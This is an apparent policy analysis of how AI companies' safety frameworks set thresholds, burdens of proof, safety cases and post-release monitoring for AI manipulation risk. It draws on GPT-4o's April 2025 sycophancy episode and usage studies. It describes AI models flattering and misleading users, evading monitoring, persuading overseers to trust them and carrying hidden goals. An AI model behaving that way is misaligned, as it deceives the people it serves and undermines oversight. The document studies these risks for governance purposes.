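The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets more definite rules for risk tiers, the levels of rising risk that a company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Companies must define tiers by what a model can do, although they may add its propensities, estimates of risk or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier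 its existing models have reached.

The code lets signatories use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, but not for the risks that every signatory must assess, including manipulation. A signatory therefore has to produce a measurable tier for manipulation even if its researchers think the science isn't ready.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Its section on manipulation has none, although it says that "this risk tier is subject to further research". OpenAI explains that the field is new, but it wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory. At the top loss-of-control tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring.

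OpenAI's other reason is that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release. This is a better argument, but the code's requirement still applies. OpenAI could have unpublished tiers, since this document is a public summary and the code requires companies to give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

Microsoft had no category for manipulation in 2025 but has since added one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) defines manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale" and rates it from low to critical using qualitative thresholds. A model gets the full assessment only if it shows advanced ability on benchmarks of reasoning, science, planning, software engineering and similar skills, none of which measure persuasion.

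That screening makes sense if the most capable models are also the most persuasive, but a developer can make a model much more persuasive with a little extra training. Microsoft rescreens a model after further training only if that training took more than a third of the computing power used for the original model, unless a law already covers it. Training for persuasion would normally take far less computing power than that.

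xAI (2026) lists manipulation among its four main risk domains. Its framework explains how the company addresses the other three, but it has no corresponding part on manipulation and gives no tier for it.

Even METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has no product to sell, set no threshold for manipulation in the sample framework it wrote for companies to adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets its second cyber tier at a model that succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical expert 40 hours. For manipulation, it quotes the EU definition, notes that someone should define a measurable tier, and leaves a blank. It does list safeguards, so METR evidently found it easier to write down what a company should do than when to do it.

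Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, went further in its July 2025 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Most of the models the lab tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively, while none had crossed it for cyberattacks. A warning that most models set off doesn't help a developer decide which one to hold back, so that decision depends largely on how clearly the red line is defined.

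| Framework | Level for manipulation | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Four levels based on human persuasion | No release above medium, no development above high |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Yellow and red lines | Stronger safeguards past yellow, suspension past red |
| METR's example, November 2025 | Left blank | Usage rules, monitoring and published instructions |
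| Microsoft, February 2026 | Low to critical | Extra review and safeguards before release at high or critical |
| Google, April 2026 | One exploratory level | Security for the model's weights, safeguards and a safety case |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | None published | Monitoring after release |
| xAI, June 2026 | None published | Release only if xAI judges the risk acceptable |

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI have not published in these frameworks any number at which manipulation would trigger safeguards.

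### Thresholds for AI research, set without an estimate of harm

One explanation for the missing numbers is that nobody understands well enough how manipulation would lead to a disaster. But the same problem affects the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Google found its threat models for that risk too abstract to quantify.

Google has two thresholds for models that accelerate AI development, although it has no estimate of harm for either. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Google recommends its strictest security for these models, stronger than for those that reach its weapons thresholds.

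One numerical sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

An uncertain mechanism therefore doesn't prevent a company from setting a trigger. But a trigger is easier to set for AI research than for manipulation. A company can observe the effect on its own research, and Google plans to use evidence about its own progress as well as formal tests. A company can also measure how fast research progresses, and full automation is a natural upper limit. Nor does it have to predict a particular disaster, because faster AI research would make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner.

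Manipulation happens among the public, where a company sees only part of the effect, and it is not obvious when a model has finished improving at persuasion. The argument about bringing other dangers closer partly applies, since a very persuasive model might talk its own overseers into trusting it. METR treats extreme or superhuman persuasion as one sign that a model could sabotage an AI company from within, but it leaves the tier for manipulating the public blank.

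The research thresholds may not be good ones. "Substantially" is as vague in Google's research level as in its manipulation level. Between August and November 2025, METR raised its own research threshold from projects that take an expert 8 hours to projects that take 40. The figure changed so quickly that it probably reflects what current models can do more than any estimate of danger. But a company that sets even an imperfect threshold has to check its models against it and explain the result, which it wouldn't have to do if it had set none.

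### Comparing models with skilled persuaders

A manipulation threshold could be modeled on Google's second research level. A model would reach it when it could do the work of a skilled fraudster, recruiter or political canvasser at the same cost or less. To test this, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to text with either the model or a professional, and compare how many changed their minds. They would not need to estimate how many people might die or lose money.

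OpenAI's medium level already compared models with ordinary people, and models passed it in 2024. Schoenegger and colleagues have since found that models can outperform people who are paid to persuade. A new threshold would therefore have to compare models with the best human persuaders, and researchers would have to decide who they are. A good fundraiser may be a poor recruiter for an extremist group, and much of a professional's skill may lie in choosing whom to approach, which a test with assigned volunteers doesn't measure.

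A larger problem is that the danger of AI manipulation may come from scale rather than skill. A model no more persuasive than an average telephone salesperson could do more damage than a brilliant fraudster if it talks to millions of people at once, but it would not trigger a threshold set at superhuman skill.

### Triggers based on behavior

A developer could also act when a model tries to manipulate people too often. This propensity takes few resources to test, and training can reduce it. A propensity threshold also captures process harm, which Google's threshold leaves out.

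xAI has used a numerical limit of this kind for a related behavior. Its 2025 framework allowed the company to release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from that year, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit is also very loose, since a model could lie in 49 tests out of 100 and still pass. The 2026 framework still treats a tendency to deceive as a concern, but xAI no longer attaches that figure to loss of control.

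Meeting a stricter limit on manipulation in ordinary use would reveal little about misuse, because someone who wants to manipulate people can instruct a model to do it. Suppose an assistant has 500 million advice conversations a month, attempts manipulation in 0.1% of them and succeeds in 5% of those attempts. Assuming one conversation per person, it manipulates 25,000 people a month. If a fraudster instructs the same model to attempt manipulation in 200,000 conversations, it manipulates 10,000 people at the same success rate. Halving the model's unprompted rate would protect 12,500 of the assistant's users but perhaps none of the fraudster's targets.

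The developer would therefore need two separate triggers, one for how often the model manipulates without being told to and one for how well it can manipulate when instructed. This combination is permitted under the EU code, but a tier based on propensity alone would not satisfy the code.

### Triggers based on exposure

Neither trigger accounts for how many people a model reaches. Suppose *N* people have conversations in which a model could mislead them, a share *p* of them make a bad decision as a result, and each loses an amount *h*. The total loss is *N* × *p* × *h*. If *H* is the smallest loss that counts as severe, the model becomes dangerous when *p* reaches *H* / (*N* × *h*).

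If the floor is $1 billion in total losses and each misled person loses $12,000, a model that has such conversations with a million people reaches the floor when it misleads 8.3% of them. With 100 million people, 0.083% is enough. The same model could therefore be safe at a small company and dangerous at a large one, so no single level of persuasiveness would be the right threshold for both. Google considers the size of a release, but only after a model has reached a threshold.

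Radiation protection is one model for regulating exposure directly. International guidelines limit the extra dose from planned sources to 1 millisievert a year for members of the public, and to an average of 20 millisieverts a year for people who work with radiation. The limits are based on the assumption that even a small dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, by about 5% per sievert, so 1 millisievert adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000. Regulators can enforce the limits without finding out whose cancer the radiation caused. With diffuse harm from manipulation, it is similarly difficult to identify who was harmed.

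Nobody has a unit of dose for manipulation. Time spent with a chatbot is easy to count, but an hour of help with a spreadsheet doesn't expose someone to as much manipulation as an hour of propaganda. The harm may also not rise in proportion to exposure, since people in the eight-week experiment who gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them were no more persuaded. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which writes the guidelines, warns against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict deaths, because the uncertainties are too large. The same warning applies to the calculation with 100 million users.

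Lawmakers can use exposure more simply, as a reason to look more closely. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate. Regulators don't have to show first that a service manipulates anyone. A similar rule for chatbots could require the largest companies to run longer and better persuasion tests, but it would not establish which results should stop a release.

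### Whether guarding the model would help

The response to a crossed threshold has to suit the harm. For models that reach its manipulation threshold, Google recommends a level of security meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing the weights. Since version 3.1, this has been the same level it recommends for its weapons and cyber thresholds. Google advises against anything much more costly, because the harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

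Theft of the weights would matter, since a thief could remove the safeguards. But access to persuasive ability is already hard to restrict. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small model that anyone can download to persuade people about as well as GPT-4o. And securing the weights doesn't stop a company's own chatbot from manipulating its users.

As well as securing a model that has reached the threshold, Google must develop safeguards and make a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model. The safeguards can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and checking users' identities. These measures are aimed at outsiders who misuse the model. They would do much less to stop a model from flattering people into dependence, or a company from giving its own chatbot a hidden goal.

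OpenAI could limit Astra's most dangerous abilities to vetted users. A developer can't restrict persuasion this way, because a model uses the same abilities to explain a tax form or encourage someone to see a doctor. A threshold like OpenAI's old one would therefore have held back the whole model, and a company has a strong reason to avoid that, especially when the test that triggers it is weak.

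Some of the safeguards that METR lists are a better match for manipulation. A company would promise not to train or instruct its model to secretly influence users' opinions, and would publish the model's standing instructions so that outsiders could check. It would also work with social media platforms and other businesses that use the model, and watch for large-scale propaganda. None of these steps requires a precise threshold, and a company could take most of them now.

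Google's argument for lighter security relies on society's defenses, including the public's caution. This calls for telling the public about a persuasive model, since people can be more careful with it only if they know about it. If a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, Google says it aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" and may tell other outside organizations, but it does not promise to tell the public.

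## Deciding who must prove what

A vague threshold and a small test will often leave a developer unsure whether a model is dangerous. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must supply evidence and what happens if nobody can. Safeguards could apply by default unless the developer can rule out danger, or they could apply only once someone shows danger. Both defaults lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but when it is missing, only the second lets the developer release the model without safeguards.

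### "Cannot rule out"

Developers have adopted the cautious default for weapons. Google allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it labels the model "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, described in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), passed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold, but further analysis showed that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under a revised framework that Google considers better matched to real-world harm. The company still kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

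OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence, as with Astra in August 2026. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing whether the model needed them.

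### How manipulation gets the weaker default

Google's rule formally covers manipulation, but the company has handled doubtful results differently in its manipulation tests than in its cyber tests. In the cyber tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the hardest challenges through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly, so they counted both as successes to "err on the side of caution". In the manipulation tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor. Google reported no evidence that this had made the model more effective at manipulation, although its study was small enough to miss a sizable increase.

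This difference has a reasonable defense. Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, while Google says the model's results were not close to the one for manipulation. A company doesn't have to treat every uncertain result as a danger if the model is far below the threshold. But Google hasn't published the alert threshold for manipulation, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model was.

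OpenAI has published no risk tiers for manipulation, so there is no tier it could fail to rule out. Its *Preparedness Framework* also excludes some harms at an earlier stage by requiring that a tracked risk be measurable. The cautious default therefore never applies to a harm that nobody can measure.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this kind of neglect is systematic. Their example is social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hateful statements about a group, but the model may still make subtler negative associations with that group. Researchers know more about the first problem because it is easier to study. Manipulation is similar in that evaluators can count instances of crude pressure but mostly can't count cases where a model misleads through its choice of true facts.

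Companies also have a legal reason not to study manipulation. Casper and colleagues quote advice from a legal website warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could help an opposing lawyer in court. If safeguards apply only after someone shows danger, a company that doesn't study manipulation has nothing to disclose and avoids the risk of producing evidence against itself.

### What a null result proves

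Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor and found no statistically significant difference in efficacy. Either the models were equally effective or the study was too small to reveal the difference. One can judge which is more likely by calculating how large a difference the study would probably have detected.

If two groups have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> people, and a share *q* of them would normally sign a petition or change their minds, the smallest gap the study can reliably detect is about

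2.8 × √[*q*(1 − *q*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)]

"Reliably" means with an 80% chance, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, from the 80% chance. With groups of 421 and 189 and a share near 50%, the formula gives about 12 percentage points.

Even that is probably too optimistic. The two groups add up to 610, the whole sample, but Google tested two models. It gives the figures 421 and 189 "for each model" without explaining how it divided the participants. The two models most likely shared the 421. Google may have used even fewer people for each belief measure, because in the method Akbulut and colleagues describe, each participant counts toward only one of the two measures.

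| Comparison | Approximate group sizes | Smallest gap reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| A model against flashcards, if all 421 people used it | 421 and 189 | 12 points |
| A model against flashcards, if two models split the 421 equally | 210 and 189 | 14 points |
| One model against the other, after an equal split | 210 and 210 | 14 points |
| One model against the other, on one belief measure | 105 and 105 | 19 points |

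These gaps are large. In the bigger policy experiments, a conversation with the explicitly steered model raised petition signing by about 7 points compared with flip cards. If Gemini 3 Pro had improved on its predecessor by that much, Google's release study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

A null result can be good evidence of safety if the developer decides in advance how large an increase it would tolerate, then shows that the whole confidence interval lies below that figure. Drug researchers use this design, called a non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment isn't unacceptably worse than an old one. To rule out a 5-point increase in petition signing, a developer would need about 1,570 people per model, assuming the two models are equally persuasive. A large company could afford that, and Akbulut and colleagues recruited far more people.

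For manipulation, "cannot rule out" would then mean that the upper end of the confidence interval was above the tolerated increase. Someone would still have to choose that increase and check that the older model was an acceptable standard.

### When a small probability is enough

A company that can't rule out a danger still has to decide whether it is likely enough to justify acting. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will occur without safeguards, *C* the cost of acting needlessly, and *L* the net loss from failing to act when the danger is real, which is the damage safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost.

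Acting turns out to be needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − *p*)*C*. The expected cost of failing to act is *pL*. Acting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards against biological weapons would cost a company and its users $50 million in delays and refused questions, and that failing to add necessary ones would cause a net loss of $100 billion. The company should add safeguards if the probability that they are needed is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. With stakes this unequal, it makes sense to add them without proof that the model is dangerous.

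Suppose that safeguards against manipulation would also cost $50 million, and that without them a model would cause $200 million in net fraud losses and switch 60,000 votes. How likely these harms must be to justify the safeguards depends on the value placed on each switched vote.

| Value placed on each vote | *L* | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | 20% |
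| $10,000 | $800 million | 5.9% |
| $1 million | $60.2 billion | 0.08% |

Three analysts could agree that the probability is 3% and still disagree about whether to act, because only the one who values a vote at $1 million would. Better experiments might change the 3% estimate, but they wouldn't show how much a vote is worth, so the rule can't settle the disagreement.

It can still be used in reverse, to find the break-even value of *L*. At a probability of 3%, the $50 million safeguard is worthwhile if *L* is more than about $1.6 billion, or roughly $24,000 per vote after subtracting the fraud. People who can't agree on an exact value may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even point.

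The rule also favors cheap measures. At the same probability, a measure that costs $100,000 is worthwhile if it would prevent a net loss of more than about $3.2 million. The $100,000 might pay for a larger persuasion study before release, but a study can prevent harm only if the company would change its plans in response to the results.

### The dispute over precaution

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. A well-known environmental version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.

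*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis of states' duties to regulate AI, distinguishes stronger and weaker readings of the precautionary principle. On the strong reading, whoever creates a danger must show that it is acceptable. On a weaker one, governments may regulate early but don't have to. The paper supports the strong reading with a dissent by Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, written in 1995 when New Zealand tried to reopen a case against French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party causing a danger should carry the burden of proof because it may hold most of the information about that danger.

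AI developers hold the models, the test results and the conversation logs, so Weeramantry's argument applies to them too. It applies less fully to manipulation than to a nuclear test, because a company can read what its chatbot wrote but usually can't see how the user voted or invested afterwards. International law gives the strong reading of the precautionary principle only limited support. Weeramantry was in the minority, and in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeals body held that the principle doesn't by itself override the normal rules for interpreting treaties.

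The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids the precautions it seems to require, because those precautions carry risks too. If regulators block a new drug because it might be dangerous, some patients may die without it. People overlook this because they notice the risks of something new more readily than the risks of going without it.

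Persuasive AI is a good example, because safeguards that make a model less persuasive can also weaken its good advice. A rule against manipulation could also threaten political speech, because officials would have to decide which arguments are unfair and might mostly pick their opponents' arguments. Even without a law, a cautious company might train its models to avoid any controversial argument. These drawbacks belong in *C*, and they are about as hard to measure as the harm of a distorted vote.

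The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's general objection, that precaution must always defeat itself, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also prohibit it, and that regulators should choose the consistent options with smaller drawbacks. By this standard, a ban on persuasive chatbots would be hard to defend if it could plausibly cause harms as serious as those it prevented. A requirement to test chatbots, or to disclose when a company has told one to promote its own products, would be much easier to defend. Regulators would still need to compare harms to apply Steel's conditions.

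Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including risk assessments by developers and outsiders, reports on how people use a system after release, and protection for whistleblowers.

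Their opponents disagree with one another. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues want risks to "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. The investor Martin Casado would wait until researchers understand how much AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of disaster from advanced AI because there is no past data to calibrate them. Under Bommasani's standard, governments could still require companies to run tests and publish the results, because such a rule commits a government to very little. It is harder to hold Casado's position and oppose such tests, since someone has to measure how much risk AI adds.

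Casper and colleagues are less convincing on cost. They call the risk of imposing some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true for the largest companies but not for a small one that has to pay for human experiments. They also want rules that don't single out particular risks. That could leave the gap on manipulation open, because a developer can document its other risks at length and write almost nothing about one it doesn't know how to measure. To close it, a process rule would have to name manipulation and set a minimum test.

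### How researchers proved that smoking causes cancer

Tobacco is the standard example of a diffuse harm that industry denied for too long. Smoking kills people one at a time, decades after they start, and many smokers never get lung cancer, so no single death could prove that smoking was the cause.

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published interviews with patients in London hospitals. Of 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 similar men with other illnesses. Critics replied that sick people might misremember their habits, or that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and cancer. So in 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors about their smoking, received about 40,000 usable replies, and tracked deaths among those who had replied. By 1956, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at more than 20 times the rate of nonsmokers, and the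 rate was lower among those who had given up.

The size of smoking's effect on lung cancer helped answer the critics. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if a hidden trait alone explained why smokers had nine times the risk, that trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among others, and nobody could find one. But if a chatbot's users were 5% more likely than other people to hold some false belief, a trait only slightly more common among them could explain the difference.

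In a 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. A year earlier, the US Surgeon General had used a shorter list in declaring smoking a cause of lung cancer. Hill did not regard his nine as a checklist, and he thought none could settle the matter alone.

| Hill's consideration | Smoking and lung cancer | Manipulation by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
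| Strength | About ten times the risk | From about 1 point to more than 20, depending on the conversation |
| Consistency | Similar results in many countries | Many experiments show an effect, but its size varies widely |
| Specificity | Partial, since smoking causes other diseases | Weak, since many influences produce the same belief |
| Timing | Smoking comes first | Clear in experiments |
| Dose | More cigarettes, more cancer | Unclear |
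| Plausibility | Tobacco tar causes tumors in animals | High, since people can clearly be persuaded |
| Coherence with other facts | Lung cancer rose after smoking spread | No national trend yet traced to chatbots |
| Experiment | Risk falls when people stop | Trials can test opinions but not severe harm |
| Analogy | Other inhaled substances cause cancer | Propaganda and deceptive advertising |

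Researchers studying manipulation can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, which largely rules out hidden traits as the explanation for any effect. Doll and Hill lacked this great advantage because nobody could ethically assign people to smoke. But manipulation researchers have more trouble identifying the harm. Nobody can tell from a vote alone whether manipulation produced it, whereas a pathologist can identify lung cancer without knowing whether the patient smoked.

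Delay also makes their task harder. Fourteen years passed between the first London results and the Surgeon General's report, and American cigarette packs carried no warning until 1966. The US Food and Drug Administration gained authority over tobacco only in 2009. Cigarettes changed slowly enough for a study begun in 1951 to remain relevant, but a developer may replace a chatbot within months. As chatbots spread, researchers will also have fewer people who have never used one to compare with users.

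Casper and colleagues use this history to show how calls for more evidence can be a tactic. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard demands for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

The history is selective, though, because people remember the warnings that proved right. In 1977, the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. The government dropped the requirement in 2000, after researchers concluded that the mechanism didn't apply to humans. Some fears about AI manipulation could also prove unfounded.

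Hill's own advice is more useful than Green's. He thought that slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence could justify action against a hazard at work. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoyed. His advice puts the decision rule into words, requiring stronger evidence when a mistaken precaution would do more harm.

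### What a safety case for manipulation would have to argue

Engineers who build dangerous systems often bear the burden of proof and must make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise construction use safety cases.

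Google requires a full argument that a model is safe only when the model has reached a critical capability threshold. For manipulation, that threshold is exploratory, and Google must use it to conclude that a model may be dangerous before anyone has to make the argument.

The argument starts with a broad claim, which the developer breaks into smaller claims it can test. For manipulation, the broad claim might be that a particular chatbot, offered to a stated number of people, will not add more than a stated amount of harm. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) covers AI systems that might manipulate a developer's own staff. It gives three ways to support a similar claim about such a system: the model is unable to manipulate staff, controls would stop it, or it wouldn't try.

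*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls the first and simplest an inability argument, and sketches one for current models. In the sketch, the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, sets red lines for dangerous capabilities, and presents evidence that the model has not crossed them. The paper does not claim that the sketch would be enough for a real system.

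This argument is weaker for manipulation when a product has many users. In the earlier example, a product causes severe harm if bad decisions cost its users $1 billion in total, at $12,000 each. With a million users, the developer would have to rule out an increase of 8.3 percentage points in the share who make a bad decision. If such decisions are common, that takes a trial with about 565 people per group. With 100 million users, the developer would have to rule out an increase of 0.083 points, which requires ten thousand times as many volunteers, or more than 5 million per group. Even if only 1% of people would normally make the bad decision, the trial would need over 200,000 per group. A trial could therefore show that a small product stays below the threshold for severe harm, but could hardly do so for a mass-market chatbot.

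A developer could argue instead that its safeguards are good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. For manipulation, the evidence would include how often the model refuses to run a deceptive campaign and how easily users can get around the refusals. But safeguards against misuse can't show that the model won't manipulate users on its own. For that, the developer would need evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, including long ones with lonely or distressed people. It would also have to show that its own instructions to the model contain no hidden goals.

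Google may also consider two other factors when it judges the remaining risk, and both could mislead it about manipulation. The first is whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, since a new release may then add little risk. But five companies could each truthfully make that argument while their products together did serious damage. The second is how often related harms have occurred. A short list of incidents is reassuring for bombings, because people notice them, but manipulation could be common and still leave almost no record.

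Developers also have to assume how quickly they would react if a safeguard failed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses one month, which it describes as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer would need to notice and correct a growing risk. A developer making the same argument about manipulation would first have to show that it would notice the risk growing.

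## Monitoring deployed systems when tests before release are not enough

A developer can notice a growing risk only if it watches how people use a model after release. OpenAI has published no risk tiers for manipulation. It argues that monitoring handles many of these risks better than tests before release do, and gives influence operations as its example.

The argument has some force, because a release test involves a few hundred volunteers in a single session, while a monitoring team can study what millions of people ask for, including in conversations that last for weeks. But when a company's own chatbot flatters a user, the company can often see signs of the effect in the user's replies, whereas it knows little about who reads a propagandist's posts elsewhere. OpenAI's example, propaganda, is therefore the harder case to monitor.

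### From a flagged conversation to a response

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, models that flag conversations breaking a rule or showing a worrying pattern. Staff review some of the flagged conversations, and investigators look for accounts that seem to work together. OpenAI also uses reports from employees, users, regulators and the press. Under its incident response plan, staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, look for the root cause, contain the damage and check whether the law requires a report.

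That procedure suits a faulty update or a network of fake accounts. But if a chatbot slowly makes a small share of its users dependent, each conversation may look harmless, and the company will find the problem only in statistics from many conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI has worked on recognizing risks that become clear only gradually, but its work focuses on self-harm and harm to others.

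### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's monitoring caught sycophancy in GPT-4o that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to the model combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

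Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and it had no release test for sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand felt that its behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in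 GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases over behavioral problems, such as deception or personality, even when it could measure them only roughly. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

OpenAI found and reversed the problem within a week, which is good evidence for monitoring. But the episode gives little reason to monitor instead of testing, because a sycophancy test needs only transcripts. OpenAI could have run one before the release, and later concluded that it should have.

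The change was also sudden and easy to notice. The version that OpenAI restored also had critics. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarizes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI first released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI detected only the part of the problem that the change added that week.

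### What companies have found in ordinary conversations

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of distress or dependence. The table lists the paper's rates and converts them into numbers of people, assuming the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around then.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users |
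|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The first two rows count people in distress, whatever the cause. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large would have many such users. Emotional attachment is more closely tied to the product, but the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT encouraged the attachment or lonely people sought ChatGPT out.

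The same uncertainty affects the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. The New York Times reported that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use it more.

OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80% in real traffic. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations of this kind, they found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The two comparisons used different older models and different conversations, so both figures can be correct, but the first suggests a much larger improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

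For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic looked for a broader set of effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgments over to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions. Software grouped the results into summaries, so the researchers did not read individual conversations.

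Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates were about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

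The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of users acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample, and signs of regretted or uncharacteristic actions in 0.018%, about 270. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

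Most often, users asked for approval or a decision and Claude supplied it, so much of this was not manipulation in the usual sense. False beliefs most often came from flattery and agreement, while outright invention was rare.

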